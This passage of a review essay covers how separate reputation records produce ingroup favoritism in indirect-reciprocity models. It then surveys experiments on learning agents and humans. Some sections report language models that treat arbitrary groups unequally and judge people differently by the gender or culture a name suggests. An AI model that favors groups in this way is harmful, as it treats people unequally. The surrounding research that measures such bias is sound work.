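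People who always help do poorly under stern judging, as they do with a single record. In the example with ten groups, b = 3 and c = 1, they earn 1.07 per round, while discriminators earn 1.6. Unconditional helpers can invade only if people meet insiders less often than they would by chance (θ below 1/M) and b/c is high.

The table gives the range of b/c in which discriminators resist both kinds of invader, for small μ.

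| Ingroup interaction rate (θ) | Simple standing | Stern judging, two groups | Stern judging, ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 1.25 | 1.36 to 1.67 | above 3.86 |
| 0.6 | 1 to 2.5 | above 1.43 | above 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 10 | above 1.10 | above 1.11 |

When help is valuable and people mostly meet insiders, the strong bias under stern judging is secure, but the weak bias under simple standing can erode slightly. Nakamura and Masuda found intermediate results for observers who mix the two rules. Both limits on b/c rise as observers use stern judging more often.

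A player would gain nothing by adding an explicit bias. Suppose a newcomer under stern judging discriminates among insiders but refuses every outsider. With ten groups, θ = 0.6, b = 3 and c = 1, the same equations show that he earns 1.41 per round, while a discriminator earns 1.6. He saves c by not helping outsiders, but his own group disapproves whenever he refuses an outsider it regards as good. With very many groups, he does worse than a discriminator whenever bθ > c, which is also the condition for keeping out defectors.

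The difference between the two rules reflects a more general result. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined 1,048,576 combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule in populations with one public record in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. The most stable cooperative combinations were all consistent, meaning that observers approve of exactly the actions that the action rule prescribes. Stern judging is consistent with helping only the good. Simple standing is not, because observers also approve when a donor helps a bad recipient, which a discriminator never does. Disapproving of such help keeps unconditional helpers out, but it also makes the bias much larger when groups keep separate records.

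### Which rule wins when groups differ

Different groups may judge by different rules, and a group might adopt the rule of a more successful group. Nakamura and Masuda simulated 8 or 20 groups, some using stern judging and the rest simple standing. As more groups used stern judging, people in both kinds of group helped less overall and showed a larger ingroup bias.

When help was worth twice its cost, people in stern-judging groups always earned more than people in simple-standing groups, so stern judging should spread to every group. When help was worth six times its cost, people in stern groups earned more only if there were already many such groups, and either rule could persist once it was common. Simple standing became easier to reach as help became more valuable. When help was worth four times its cost, a population of 20 groups could also settle on either rule, but a population of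 eight groups that began with simple standing would end up with one or two stern groups.

In this model, groups change their rules but people stay in their groups. Kessinger and colleagues instead model people who can switch between two groups, each of which keeps its own record. Everyone is a discriminator and meets everyone else. Occasionally, a person compares payoffs with someone chosen at random, and is more likely to join that person's group if its members earn more. The table gives Kessinger and colleagues' figures for groups of equal size, with a 2% chance of each kind of error.

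| Group's own rule | Other group's rule | Share of its own members it sees as good | Share of the other group it sees as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 0.96 | 0.83 |

If both groups use the same rule, the larger one grows until it contains everybody. Suppose both use stern judging, one has 60% of the population, and the shares in the first row still hold. A member of the larger group has a good reputation with 97% of her own group and 47% of the other, or 77% of the population, compared with 67% for a member of the smaller group. With b = 3 and c = 1, they earn about 1.54 and 1.34 per round, so people move to the larger group and its advantage increases. But a group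 that uses simple standing or stern judging can displace one that uses image scoring, however small it starts.

Stern judging usually wins because a stern group receives more help from the other group than it gives. In the last two rows of the table, the stern group helps 75% of the simple-standing group, while the simple-standing group helps 83% of the stern group. Both groups treat their own members equally well. At equal sizes with b = 3 and c = 1, members of the stern group therefore earn about 0.16 more per round than members of the other group, so the stern group can take over even when it starts as a minority. Simple standing is too tolerant of disagreement to compete. Shunning can beat stern judging when help is worth only twice its cost, but as the shunning group grows, the population passes through a stage where defectors can invade.

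This advantage depends on people sharing a record of reputations. In a version where people choose a rule but judge others privately, stern judging did badly and simple standing beat the other rules over a range of benefits.

When stern judging wins, the favoritism also ends, because everyone is then in one group using one record, with no outsiders to disagree about. The bias lasts only if something, perhaps language, ancestry or distance, stops people from moving to the group that does better. If people cannot move but groups can change their rules, as in Nakamura and Masuda's simulations, competition can leave every group judging sternly and the bias at its largest.

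### More groups, and more contact within them

Kessinger and colleagues also fixed group membership and let people copy strategies. When everyone judges sternly, adding groups makes cooperation less frequent and less stable. People help about 91% of the time with one group and about 71% with two. For discriminators to resist defectors when b = 2 and c = 1, the average person must have a good reputation with about 67% of the population. That share is 72% with two groups but falls to about 64% with three, so defectors take over.

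Nakamura and Masuda's formula leads to the same conclusion. If people meet at random (θ = 1/M), the minimum b/c is (M + 1)/2. Help must therefore be worth at least 1.5 times its cost with two groups, 2 times with three and 5.5 times with ten. Shunning is even more fragile. Simple standing holds up with any number of groups, though in Kessinger and colleagues' example some people end up helping unconditionally when there are five or more.

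Insular contact counteracts the effect of extra groups. Kessinger and colleagues model it by setting the probability that two people from different groups meet below one. This raises the average reputation, because more of the observed interactions are within groups. It also lowers the reputation that discriminators need to resist defectors, because a larger share of help comes from people who share their record. With strong insularity, stern judging could sustain cooperation among as many as five groups. By Nakamura and Masuda's formula, five groups with b/c = 2 need about 45% of people's meetings to be with insiders, whereas random meeting would give 20%.

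In the model, people who avoid outsiders more than others do always earn more, except under image scoring, where group membership makes no difference. The population therefore becomes steadily more insular unless dealing with outsiders brings larger benefits than dealing with insiders.

None of this removes favoritism under stern judging, where the bias does not depend on θ. Insularity allows both cooperation and the bias to last.

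### Local reputation against wider cooperation

A good reputation within a local group can also undermine cooperation that would benefit everyone. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models a population divided into equal local groups. Each person can contribute to a pool shared by the whole population, to one shared only by their local group, or to neither. Each person then meets a random member of their local group and decides whether to help, and may consider what that member contributed and whether they have helped others.

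In one of their examples with five local groups, a contribution costs 1 and returns 3 if it goes to the wide pool or 2 if it goes to a local one. If everyone contributes to the wide pool, each person earns 3 − 1 = 2, leaving aside the help exchanged afterwards. If one local group switches to its own pool, its members still receive 2.4 from the other four groups' contributions, plus 2 from their own pool. After subtracting the contribution of 1, they earn 3.4, so other groups have reason to switch too. Once all five have switched, each person earns 2 − 1 = 1.

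A whole local group gains by switching if the local return exceeds the wide return divided by the number of groups, which here means 2 > 0.6. (The inequality is reversed in the paper, but the surrounding text and the simulated results are consistent with this version.) The condition is easier to meet when there are more local groups.

Reputation does not stop the switch, because people receive help only from their local group. If all its members contribute locally and approve of doing so, contributing locally doesn't hurt their reputation with the people whose help they need. Panchanathan and Boyd had shown that people can sustain a public good by refusing to help those who don't contribute, but their model had only one group. In *Think global, act local*, an experiment by Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), participants in groups of about 39 likewise cooperated less with neighbors who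 contributed little to a common pool, and low contributors gave more when both neighbors refused to cooperate with them. But those participants had no local pool competing for their contributions.

The favoritism in Schnell and Muthukrishna's model is more explicit than in Nakamura and Masuda's. People choose a pool knowing that it excludes outsiders, and some strategies help only those who contributed locally. The model has no ingroup bias in the sense of ρ, because nobody can help an outsider directly.

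Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, objected to that last restriction. If people often meet members of other groups, they need a good reputation in those groups too, and strategies that reward those who cooperate across groups can evolve. In an experiment with frequent contact between groups, participants helped insiders and outsiders at similar rates. Outsiders rewarded people who had contributed to the wider pool more than people who had contributed only to their own group's pool.

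The two sides largely agree about the mechanism. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Reply to Gross et al*, accept that wide cooperation would be more stable if people met outsiders more often than insiders. But they argue that people meet insiders more often, almost by definition, and that Gross and colleagues' own model then also favors local cooperation. Whether wide cooperation lasts would therefore depend on how often people meet outsiders, which varies between societies.

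### One record for everyone

Since the bias comes from disagreement between groups, anything that makes their records agree should reduce it. Researchers have studied several ways of restoring agreement, but mostly in populations without groups, where each person judges privately. Their results are about how much people cooperate, so the effect on ingroup bias usually has to be calculated separately.

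A public institution is the most direct remedy. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models one as a small panel whose members each judge everyone. The panel announces that a person is good if enough members think so. Under each of the four assessment rules, a panel of the right size and strictness produced far more cooperation than private judgment did. Two members were usually enough. Strict panels, which require every member's approval, worked best with stern judging and simple standing. Tolerant panels worked best with image scoring and shunning, where a single meeting with a bad recipient can otherwise ruin a good person's reputation.

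People who rely on the panel earn more than people who judge privately, so reliance on it can spread by itself. But the panel still needs funding, and its members must stay honest. Kessinger and Plotkin found that a tax can fund the panel if the panel audits people and gives evaders a bad reputation. Discriminators gain nothing by evading if the chance of an audit exceeds the ratio of the tax to the highest tax people would rationally pay. Auditing the panel's members can similarly make bribery unprofitable.

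An institution's effect on ingroup bias depends on whom it serves. One record used by all groups removes the bias, for the reason given in the argument about shared errors. A separate institution for each group leaves the bias unchanged, because the observer in Nakamura and Masuda's model is already a one-member panel serving a single group. An institution that only some people trust falls between these cases. Kessinger and colleagues show that its followers behave like one large group among many tiny ones.

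### Judging from the donor's side, and gossip between groups

Observers can also reduce disagreement if they judge an act by the donor's opinion of the recipient rather than their own. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls this empathy and gives each observer a probability E of doing it. In the earlier example, an empathetic observer in group 2 would approve of Bob for helping Ann, because Bob's group regards her as good.

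The simulations had 100 people and no groups, and help gave the recipient five times what the giver lost. As empathy rose from zero to one, average cooperation went from almost none to almost complete, depending on the rule for judging reputations. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high, but image scoring and simple standing did better when it was low. Empathy can also spread by imitation.

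When the same observer is placed in Nakamura and Masuda's two-group model, judging one act in ten from the donor's point of view reduces the bias from 0.49 to 0.13 under stern judging with μ = 0.01. As with occasional leniency, each such judgment can stop a mistake from spreading.

However, the empathy has to cross group lines, because insiders already share the donor's record of reputations and considering her point of view changes nothing for them. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that adults often fail to empathize with people from unfamiliar groups, which is where empathy would matter here. In the later paper on institutions, they add that a donor could pretend to think badly of a recipient to excuse a selfish refusal.

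Gossip brings opinions together without anyone having to imagine another person's view. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) model people who observe one another's acts, judge them privately, and then talk before the next round. With no gossip, the result is the same as under private judgment, and with unlimited gossip it is the same as with a public record. They calculated the critical amount of gossip between these extremes above which cooperation becomes stable. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same critical amount from a more general theory of how closely people's opinions agree.

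These models treat the population as a single community, so they do not show how much gossip between groups is needed to reduce the ingroup bias. For a rough estimate, suppose that for some share of acts, the two groups talk and both adopt the verdict of one observer, who is equally likely to come from either group. The table compares this gossip with empathy for two groups using stern judging with μ = 0.01.

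| Share of acts affected | Bias if outside observers take the donor's view | Bias if both groups adopt one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The assumption that groups share no gossip therefore matters under stern judging. If groups exchanged verdicts on even a tenth of people's actions, the bias would be about a quarter of its size in the basic model. This estimate assumes that people believe outsiders' gossip as readily as their own group's. If they discount it, the bias remains larger.

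### Looking twice, and judging more mildly

People can also reach agreement about a person independently, if each of them considers more of that person's acts. Under the rule that Michel-Mata and colleagues call "look twice, forgive once," each observer considers two of a person's acts and regards the person as good if at least one was good. According to Penn Today, the rule needs no gossip or institution, and it works even when people in the same society use different assessment rules.

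The rule should also greatly reduce the ingroup bias. If observers see two acts under stern judging, an outsider gets a bad reputation only when they disapprove of both. If 10% of outsiders have bad reputations, observers disapprove of both acts by a typical discriminator only about 1% of the time, so the bad reputations quickly disappear. With this change, the two-group equations give a bias far below one percentage point, down from 49 points. However, each group must see two separate acts, and groups that rarely observe outsiders might have to judge them on one.

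Researchers have tested a milder assessment rule more directly against ingroup bias than any other remedy. Replacing stern judging with simple standing removes most of the bias if groups observe outsiders' dealings with one another. The improvement may not last if rules compete, since stern groups can draw members away from lenient ones.

Murase and Hilbe found that a different rule wins. They let all 2,080 strategies that also consider the donor's own reputation compete among 50 private judges. People cooperated less than 20% of the time in a single population, but almost complete cooperation evolved over a wide range of conditions when the researchers divided the population into many groups whose members mostly copied one another. The most successful strategy used a mild rule called L1, under which observers approve of helping anyone and disapprove of refusals unless a good donor refuses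 a bad recipient.

The two studies disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether group members share information about reputations. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, members of a group agree completely about everyone's reputation, which is the condition in which stern judging does best. In Murase and Hilbe's model, members share no record, so they disagree even with others in their own group, and stern judging multiplies these disagreements. The level of agreement in real groups probably falls between the two, so neither result settles which rule people would end up using.

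Players in Murase and Hilbe's simulations never meet anyone from another group, so the simulations do not measure ingroup bias. The main difference between L1 and simple standing is that under L1, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays bad. Such encounters almost never happen when errors are rare, and using L1 in Nakamura and Masuda's model gives a bias of about μ/θ, as simple standing does.

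## Reputation and group bias among artificial agents

In the models described so far, theorists chose the rules that donors and observers follow. Computer agents that learn their own behavior offer a harder test, and several kinds have come to favor their own group. But this favoritism came from visible group labels, too little experience with outsiders, or copying others' behavior. No experiment seems to have hidden the groups from donors while giving each group its own record of reputations, so the mechanism in Nakamura and Masuda's model appears untested in learning agents.

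### Learning in a majority and a minority

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, by Smit and Santos, studies the donation game in a population split into a 90% majority group and a 10% minority group. All agents share one public record of reputations. Donors can see whether a recipient belongs to their own group, so a strategy specifies how to treat recipients with good and bad reputations in their own group and in the other group. Observers may assess encounters within a group by a different rule than encounters between groups.

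Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of assessment rules and strategies, with b = 5, c = 1 and a 1% rate for each kind of error. Only 352 were stable, and in 256 of those nobody ever helped. In 18, both groups used strategies that ignore group membership. In another 68, the majority took group membership into account and the minority never helped.

If the majority never helped, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, because it does not meet Masuda's condition bθ > c. The minority's θ is 0.1, so its bθ is 0.5, which is less than c. The majority's θ is 0.9 and its bθ is 4.5, so its members can cooperate among themselves whatever the minority does.

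The researchers then let 50 agents, 45 of them in the majority, find their own strategies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. Each agent kept a running estimate of what helping and refusing had earned it in each situation, and treated any help it received as a reward for its own latest decision as a donor. Each run lasted 250,000 interactions.

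Even with b = 10 and c = 1, the agents failed to learn fair cooperation under some rules that make it stable in theory. They learned it most reliably under stern judging and its close variants, where the two groups ended up with similar payoffs. When help was worth less, the outcome depended on how many agents started out as discriminators.

This supports the argument that a single standard and a shared record leave little room for favoritism, even when agents are free to discriminate by group. It can't show what would happen with separate records. Stern judging, the easiest rule for these agents to learn, also produces the largest bias in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

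### Favoritism from too little experience

Agents can also come to favor their own kind without any reputations. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents that began with no knowledge and learned from screen images. The agents gathered resources, and two agents who interacted earned more if they had gathered similar ones. An agent's own color did not affect the rewards. Some games contained only one color, and others mixed the two.

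The researchers measured bias by putting a copy of each agent in front of one red and one blue agent and recording which it approached. Agents preferred their own color. The preference was strongest in agents that had never met the other color, and it faded with training in those that had. When a wall let the two colors see each other but not interact, the bias stayed high. It disappeared in a layout where nearly every possible encounter was between a red agent and a blue one.

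In a further test, interacting with one agent in each group froze both partners for longer than usual. When this penalty was moderate, agents learned to avoid that individual more readily in their own group than in the other. Training runs in which this difference was larger also produced more bias overall. This fits Montrey and Shultz's finding that favoritism grows when people can't tell outsiders apart.

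The agents had no built-in group preference, but they learned a bias that is explicit in the sense used here, because changing an agent's color would change how others treated it.

Language models can form new biases in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of artificial groups that differed only in their labels. The models came to give different groups different tasks, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants. Newer and larger models were even less fair. People form such biases when they explore too little and judge a group by a few early results. Rewarding the models for exploring reduced the bias, while most other remedies had little effect.

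### Machines that judge by group traits

A machine that can't easily look up an individual's reputation might rely on visible traits instead. *Modelling stereotyping in cooperation systems* (Bedewi, Whitaker and colleagues, 2019) presents a general framework in which agents use a recipient's traits as a proxy for their reputation. Agents who never help can then benefit from the good reputations of others with the same traits. How much this reduces cooperation depends on how individuals share reputations. Kawakatsu and colleagues' later condition b(1 − p) > c makes one form of this problem precise. The 2019 framework concerns overall cooperation rather than ingroup bias, and stereotyping works in it only if agents can see the traits.

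Disagreement alone can also split a population into camps without producing ingroup favoritism. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions and come to trust those they agree with. Each agent had one of two arbitrary labels. The researchers made some agents overestimate their agreement with their own label and underestimate it with the other. When this bias was strong and common enough, trust followed the labels. Without the bias, the agents still polarized, but into camps unrelated to the labels, much like the camps that Bae and colleagues derived for stern judging with private opinions.

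### How language models judge and help

If groups relied on language models to keep records of reputation, the bias would depend on the models' assessment rules. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which a donor helps or refuses to help a recipient. They told the model its earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was good or bad.

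Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which puts their rules between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In simulations of a human population using these rules, Llama's rule produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private.

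In the two-group version of Nakamura and Masuda's equations, with μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, any mixture of image scoring and simple standing gives a bias below 0.02. Pure stern judging gives 0.49, though a model that only approximates it would produce less bias. Most of the models tested would therefore create little favoritism, even if each group used its own copy. However, these models are now fairly old. Nearly all of them also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender or cultural background that a name suggested, so they did not apply exactly the same standard to everyone.

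Language models may also make poor discriminators. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation sustained cooperation among them much less well than repeated meetings with the same partner. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, which is roughly the opposite of what a discriminator would do. Gossip worked better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a donation-game experiment in which no two agents met more than once. Agents wrote public comments about one another, which increased cooperation and led them to shun defectors. Neither experiment sorted the agents into groups.

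### Hidden and visible labels

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) divided twenty agents, all running the same language model, into two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, an agent met a random partner and chose an action such as cooperating, criticizing or gossiping, which changed how much the agents trusted each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee ran the experiment with each of six small models.

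When agents could not see other agents' labels, average trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.008 for every model. When labels were visible, agents trusted insiders more, by 0.014 to 0.100. Agents mentioned the group names in about 1% or less of the reasons they gave for their choices when labels were hidden, and in 7% to 31% when labels were visible.

The result with hidden labels is what Nakamura and Masuda's model predicts for this design, so it is not evidence against favoritism without explicit bias. Each agent kept its own trust scores and met partners at random, so members of the same group had no more information in common than members of different groups did.

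Visible labels also affect whom language models agree with. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models go along with a majority less often when its members carry another group's label, even an arbitrary one such as "Blue" or "Green". Such agents would probably discount gossip from outsiders, which would keep the groups' reputation records separate even if the groups communicated.

Language models may learn this favoritism from human writing. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports favorable language about ingroups and hostile language about outgroups in all four large text collections it examined, which developers commonly use to train models. The favoritism a model shows in response to a group label is therefore weak evidence about how favoritism could arise from reputations.

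Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of group labels from the effect of experience. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between an insider and an outsider. Each agent then divided more points under varied conditions. Chen ran the experiment on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

When giving away points did not reduce an agent's own total, a label alone often produced strong favoritism. Once agents could keep points for themselves, the label's median effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 in the models that had shown a large effect. The history of earlier rounds then mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also extended this favoritism to strangers with the same label, a form of stereotyping.

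Chen next replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents who had seen everyone divide points equally showed little or no favoritism. In all 18 models, agents who had seen their own group favor the other group also favored the other group. Chen argues that a model merely repeating what it had read about minimal groups would not behave this way. When one insider had been stingy and one outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the insider.

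Agents favored members of their own group even in tests without group labels because they recognized former partners by name. When Chen gave the same partners new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

These results suggest that favoritism in language models is mostly imitation of what they saw their group do, and that a good individual record can override it. But agents could see the group labels in the rounds where they built their real histories, so imitation may have amplified a bias that the labels started. GPT-6 Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies when it started without an invented history, but favored its own group after seeing a history in which others did so.

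### Using artificial agents to raise help for outsiders

Artificial agents can also influence how people treat outsiders. Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, placed agents among university students who believed that all the players were human. Players were in two groups of four, shown by color. In each round, each player gave one token to any player, including themselves, and everyone saw every gift. A token was worth the same to the giver and the recipient, so helping created no overall gain, unlike in the donation game.

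In the first study, with 280 students, the agents gave only to outsiders. This encouraged generosity in the other group but not in the agents' own group. Students there gave the agents about 36% less than they gave human insiders and rated the agents less fair. In the second study, with 360 students, each agent predicted which outsiders would return a gift and gave to one of them, or to an insider if it found none. About 70% of the agents' tokens went to outsiders. Favoritism fell over the rounds and ended lower than in games without agents. Students did not withdraw support from the agents in their own group.

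The reduction in favoritism came mainly from outsiders returning the agents' generosity, since the students did not imitate agents in their own group. Igwe and Durrheim conclude that agents need a good reputation among insiders to weaken favoritism. Their results fit that view, but the agents in the first study never gave insiders anything, so students may simply have been responding to them in the same way.

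### An experiment with separate records

The experiments that come closest to testing Nakamura and Masuda's mechanism each lack part of it.

| Experiment | Could agents or participants see the groups? | Who kept track of behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Smit and Santos | Yes | One public record |
| Köster and colleagues | Yes, by color | Each agent, from its own experience |
| Lee | Only in some conditions | Each agent, in its own trust scores |
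| Chen | Yes at first, then hidden in some tests | Each agent, in its own log |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | There were no groups | Everyone, through public gossip |
| Igwe and Durrheim | Yes, by color | Everyone, since all gifts were public |

A direct test would have agents play the donation game under neutral names, with no mention of groups. The experimenter would secretly divide them into two halves, each with its own observer and record. Both observers would see every act, judge it by the same assessment rule and enter a verdict in their own half's record. The experimenter would reverse a random 5% of verdicts, independently in each record. Donors would see only the recipient's entry in their own half's record. They would also need to have no memory of earlier decisions, since Chen's agents could recognize old partners. In a comparison condition, all agents would share one record with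 the same error rate.

Under stern judging, the two-group equations predict no bias with one record and a bias of about 0.37 with two records, after each agent has acted as donor ten times. With 1% errors, the bias after ten turns would be only about 0.15, so the error rate matters for a short experiment. Under image scoring, the equations predict no bias with either one or two records.

The experimenter could then swap the two records. If donors had favored insiders only because of the entries they saw, they would immediately start favoring outsiders. Donors who preferred their own group would switch less completely.

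Smit and Santos's learning agents could take the same test if they had two records and no information about the recipient's group. A second run with that information restored would show whether they also learn an explicit bias. They would have little incentive to do so, because refusing every outsider lowers a donor's payoff under stern judging with the values of b, c and θ used earlier.

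## Whether people favor their own group for the sake of reputation

Participants in psychological experiments nearly always see group labels, so these experiments can't show whether separate records produce a bias among people who ignore groups. They can instead test whether people who notice groups favor their own because they care more about their reputation among insiders than among outsiders.

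### Bounded generalized reciprocity

Yamagishi, Jin and Kiyonari proposed this explanation in 1999 and called it bounded generalized reciprocity. "Generalized reciprocity" is their term for indirect reciprocity, and "bounded" means that people assume it works only within their own group. According to *Unbounded Indirect Reciprocity* (Romano, Balliet and Wu, 2017), the theory holds that people expect insiders to repay cooperation, often through third parties, and that they cooperate with insiders to keep a good reputation in the group. It also holds that signs of shared group membership trigger a habit of cooperating, which evolved because people who lost their standing risked exclusion from the group.

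Suppose a member of a rowing club passes a cyclist with a flat tire. If the cyclist is wearing her club's jacket, she assumes that other members will hear what she did, and that any of them would stop for her. If the cyclist is wearing a rival club's jacket, she assumes that nobody who might help her later will find out. She therefore has a reason to stop only for the cyclist from her own club, even if she cares equally about both.

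A rower in Nakamura and Masuda's model would ignore the jacket and stop if her own club's record listed the cyclist as good.

The rewards for helping differ too. For example, two groups might use stern judging, with b = 3, c = 1, θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.01. A donor who helps an insider her group regards as good has a 99% chance of a good reputation among insiders, compared with 1% if she refuses. That difference is worth 3 × 0.6 × 0.98 = 1.76 to her. Her chance of a good reputation among outsiders is the same either way, because they regard that insider as good half the time and so approve of her half the time whether or not she helps.

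If she meets an outsider whom her group regards as good, helping him earns her the same 1.76 from insiders, plus 3 × 0.4 × 0.96 = 1.15 from outsiders, because his own group almost always regards him as good. Reputation in the model therefore rewards helping these outsiders more than helping insiders, the reverse of what bounded generalized reciprocity assumes. Outsiders get less help only because the donor's group regards half of them as bad.

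People in the model would still have reason to expect more help from insiders, who do help them more often. If they could see group labels and learn from experience, they might come to expect it, as Yamagishi's theory assumes people do.

### Valuing insiders' welfare

Tajfel came to explain favoritism differently, through social identity theory, which he developed with John Turner. The theory starts from the part of people's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. According to a review by Everett and colleagues, people who think of themselves as group members come to see themselves as interchangeable with other members, and the group becomes part of the self. Helping an insider is then a little like helping oneself. People also want their group to compare well with others because this supports their self-esteem, and they can improve the comparison by giving insiders more.

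The theory doesn't imply that identifying with a group always leads to favoritism. People in a low-status group may try to leave it or may choose a comparison that favors it. Everett and colleagues point out that research with economic games has mostly ignored these responses and studied only competition between groups. Researchers using these games usually predict that people who identify more strongly with their group will favor it more.

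*Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* recounts an objection by Rabbie, Schot and Visser to Tajfel's experiments. Participants could not give themselves money, but their earnings still depended on what others awarded them. They may have favored insiders because they expected insiders to do the same for them. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn tested this by telling some participants that outsiders, not insiders, had favored them in earlier rounds. These participants stopped favoring their own group. Others, who believed that insiders had favored them, sometimes favored their group more strongly.

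The three accounts make different predictions about what would happen if an experimenter removed particular pieces of information.

| | Bounded generalized reciprocity | Social identity | Groupwise reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the donor considers | The recipient's group | The recipient's group | The recipient's entry in the donor's own group's record |
| Why insiders get more help | The donor expects their help and wants their good opinion | The donor values their welfare and the group's standing | The record treats them more favorably |
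| If the recipient can't learn the donor's group | Favoritism disappears | Favoritism remains | Nothing changes |
| If nobody knows anything about anyone's past | Favoritism remains | Favoritism remains | Favoritism disappears |

The last row applies to nearly every experiment in this section. Participants meet an anonymous stranger and know only the stranger's group, so there are no records that could differ. Any favoritism they show must have another cause, although it may reflect habits they formed where such records exist.

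### Separating beliefs from preferences

Since a dictator can expect nothing in return, favoritism in dictator games should mainly reflect preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give something up to give the other a larger benefit, and many people will cooperate only if they think their partner will. Favoritism in this game may therefore reflect what people expect their partner to do, what they want for their partner, or both.

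A dictator may still care about reputation, so experimenters also vary what the two people know about each other's group. Under common knowledge, both people know each other's group. Under unilateral knowledge, the participant knows her partner's group, but the partner does not know hers. Suppose Anna belongs to the Klee group and gives very little to another member. Under common knowledge, he learns that someone in his own group treated him badly. Under unilateral knowledge, he can't tell whether she belongs to his group, so her choice doesn't hurt her standing there.

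If Anna favors insiders only when group membership is common knowledge, this suggests that she is protecting her reputation. The test is cleanest in a dictator game, because in a prisoner's dilemma the partner's ignorance also changes what Anna can expect from him. He can't favor her as an insider if he doesn't know that she is one.

Yamagishi and Mifune reported in 2008 that people favored insiders under common knowledge but not under unilateral knowledge, and other experimenters later got similar results. Romano and colleagues doubt that these experiments show that people care about their reputation only among insiders. In many of them, participants dealt with each other only once, so they had little to gain from a good reputation. The experimenters also did not measure whether participants were worried about their reputation. Finally, telling two people that they both know they share a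 group may make them feel more like members of it, and social identity theory would then predict the same result.

In other dictator experiments, however, people favored insiders even when their choices were anonymous. In some of these, they favored insiders much more when the recipient could identify them.

Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, tested whether people favor their own group for the sake of reputation by having the same people decide both in public and in private. They sorted students into groups by taste in paintings and gave each student £18. In each of 40 decisions, the student chose one of two lotteries for another person, and sometimes had to pay £1 or £3 to choose the one with better odds. In public trials, the other person would learn the student's decision and group, while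 in private trials that person would not know anyone had made a decision. The lotteries offered a chance to win money in one experiment and a chance to avoid losing it in a second.

In both experiments, students helped members of their own group more than outsiders, and helped more in public than in private. Neither being in public nor a better return on the money they spent increased this favoritism. Everett and colleagues concluded that people prefer to help their own group and do so largely by habit.

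This counts against the claim that people favor insiders in order to look good to them. It counts less against the claim that favoritism is an evolved habit, since a habit that arose because insiders were watching could persist when they are not. The samples were also small, at 29 and 30 people after exclusions. They were large enough to detect a moderate effect, but the researchers could have missed a slight increase in favoritism due to publicity.

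Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found that participants in 20 countries were far more generous to their own team. Favoritism was stronger among people generally inclined to share than among generally selfish people, although the pattern reversed in some countries. This difference also suggests that preferences matter, because if favoritism were mainly a calculated way to build a reputation, one would expect selfish people to show it too.

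### The average across studies

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. It covered 212 studies from 77 publications, according to *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* (Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues, 2015). People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of d = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

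The size of the gap depended on the situation.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| No mutual dependence, as in dictator games | d = 0.19 |
| Mutual dependence, as in prisoner's dilemmas | d = 0.42 |
| Common knowledge of groups, compared with unilateral | Stronger favoritism |
| Partners choose at the same time, compared with one after the other | Stronger favoritism |

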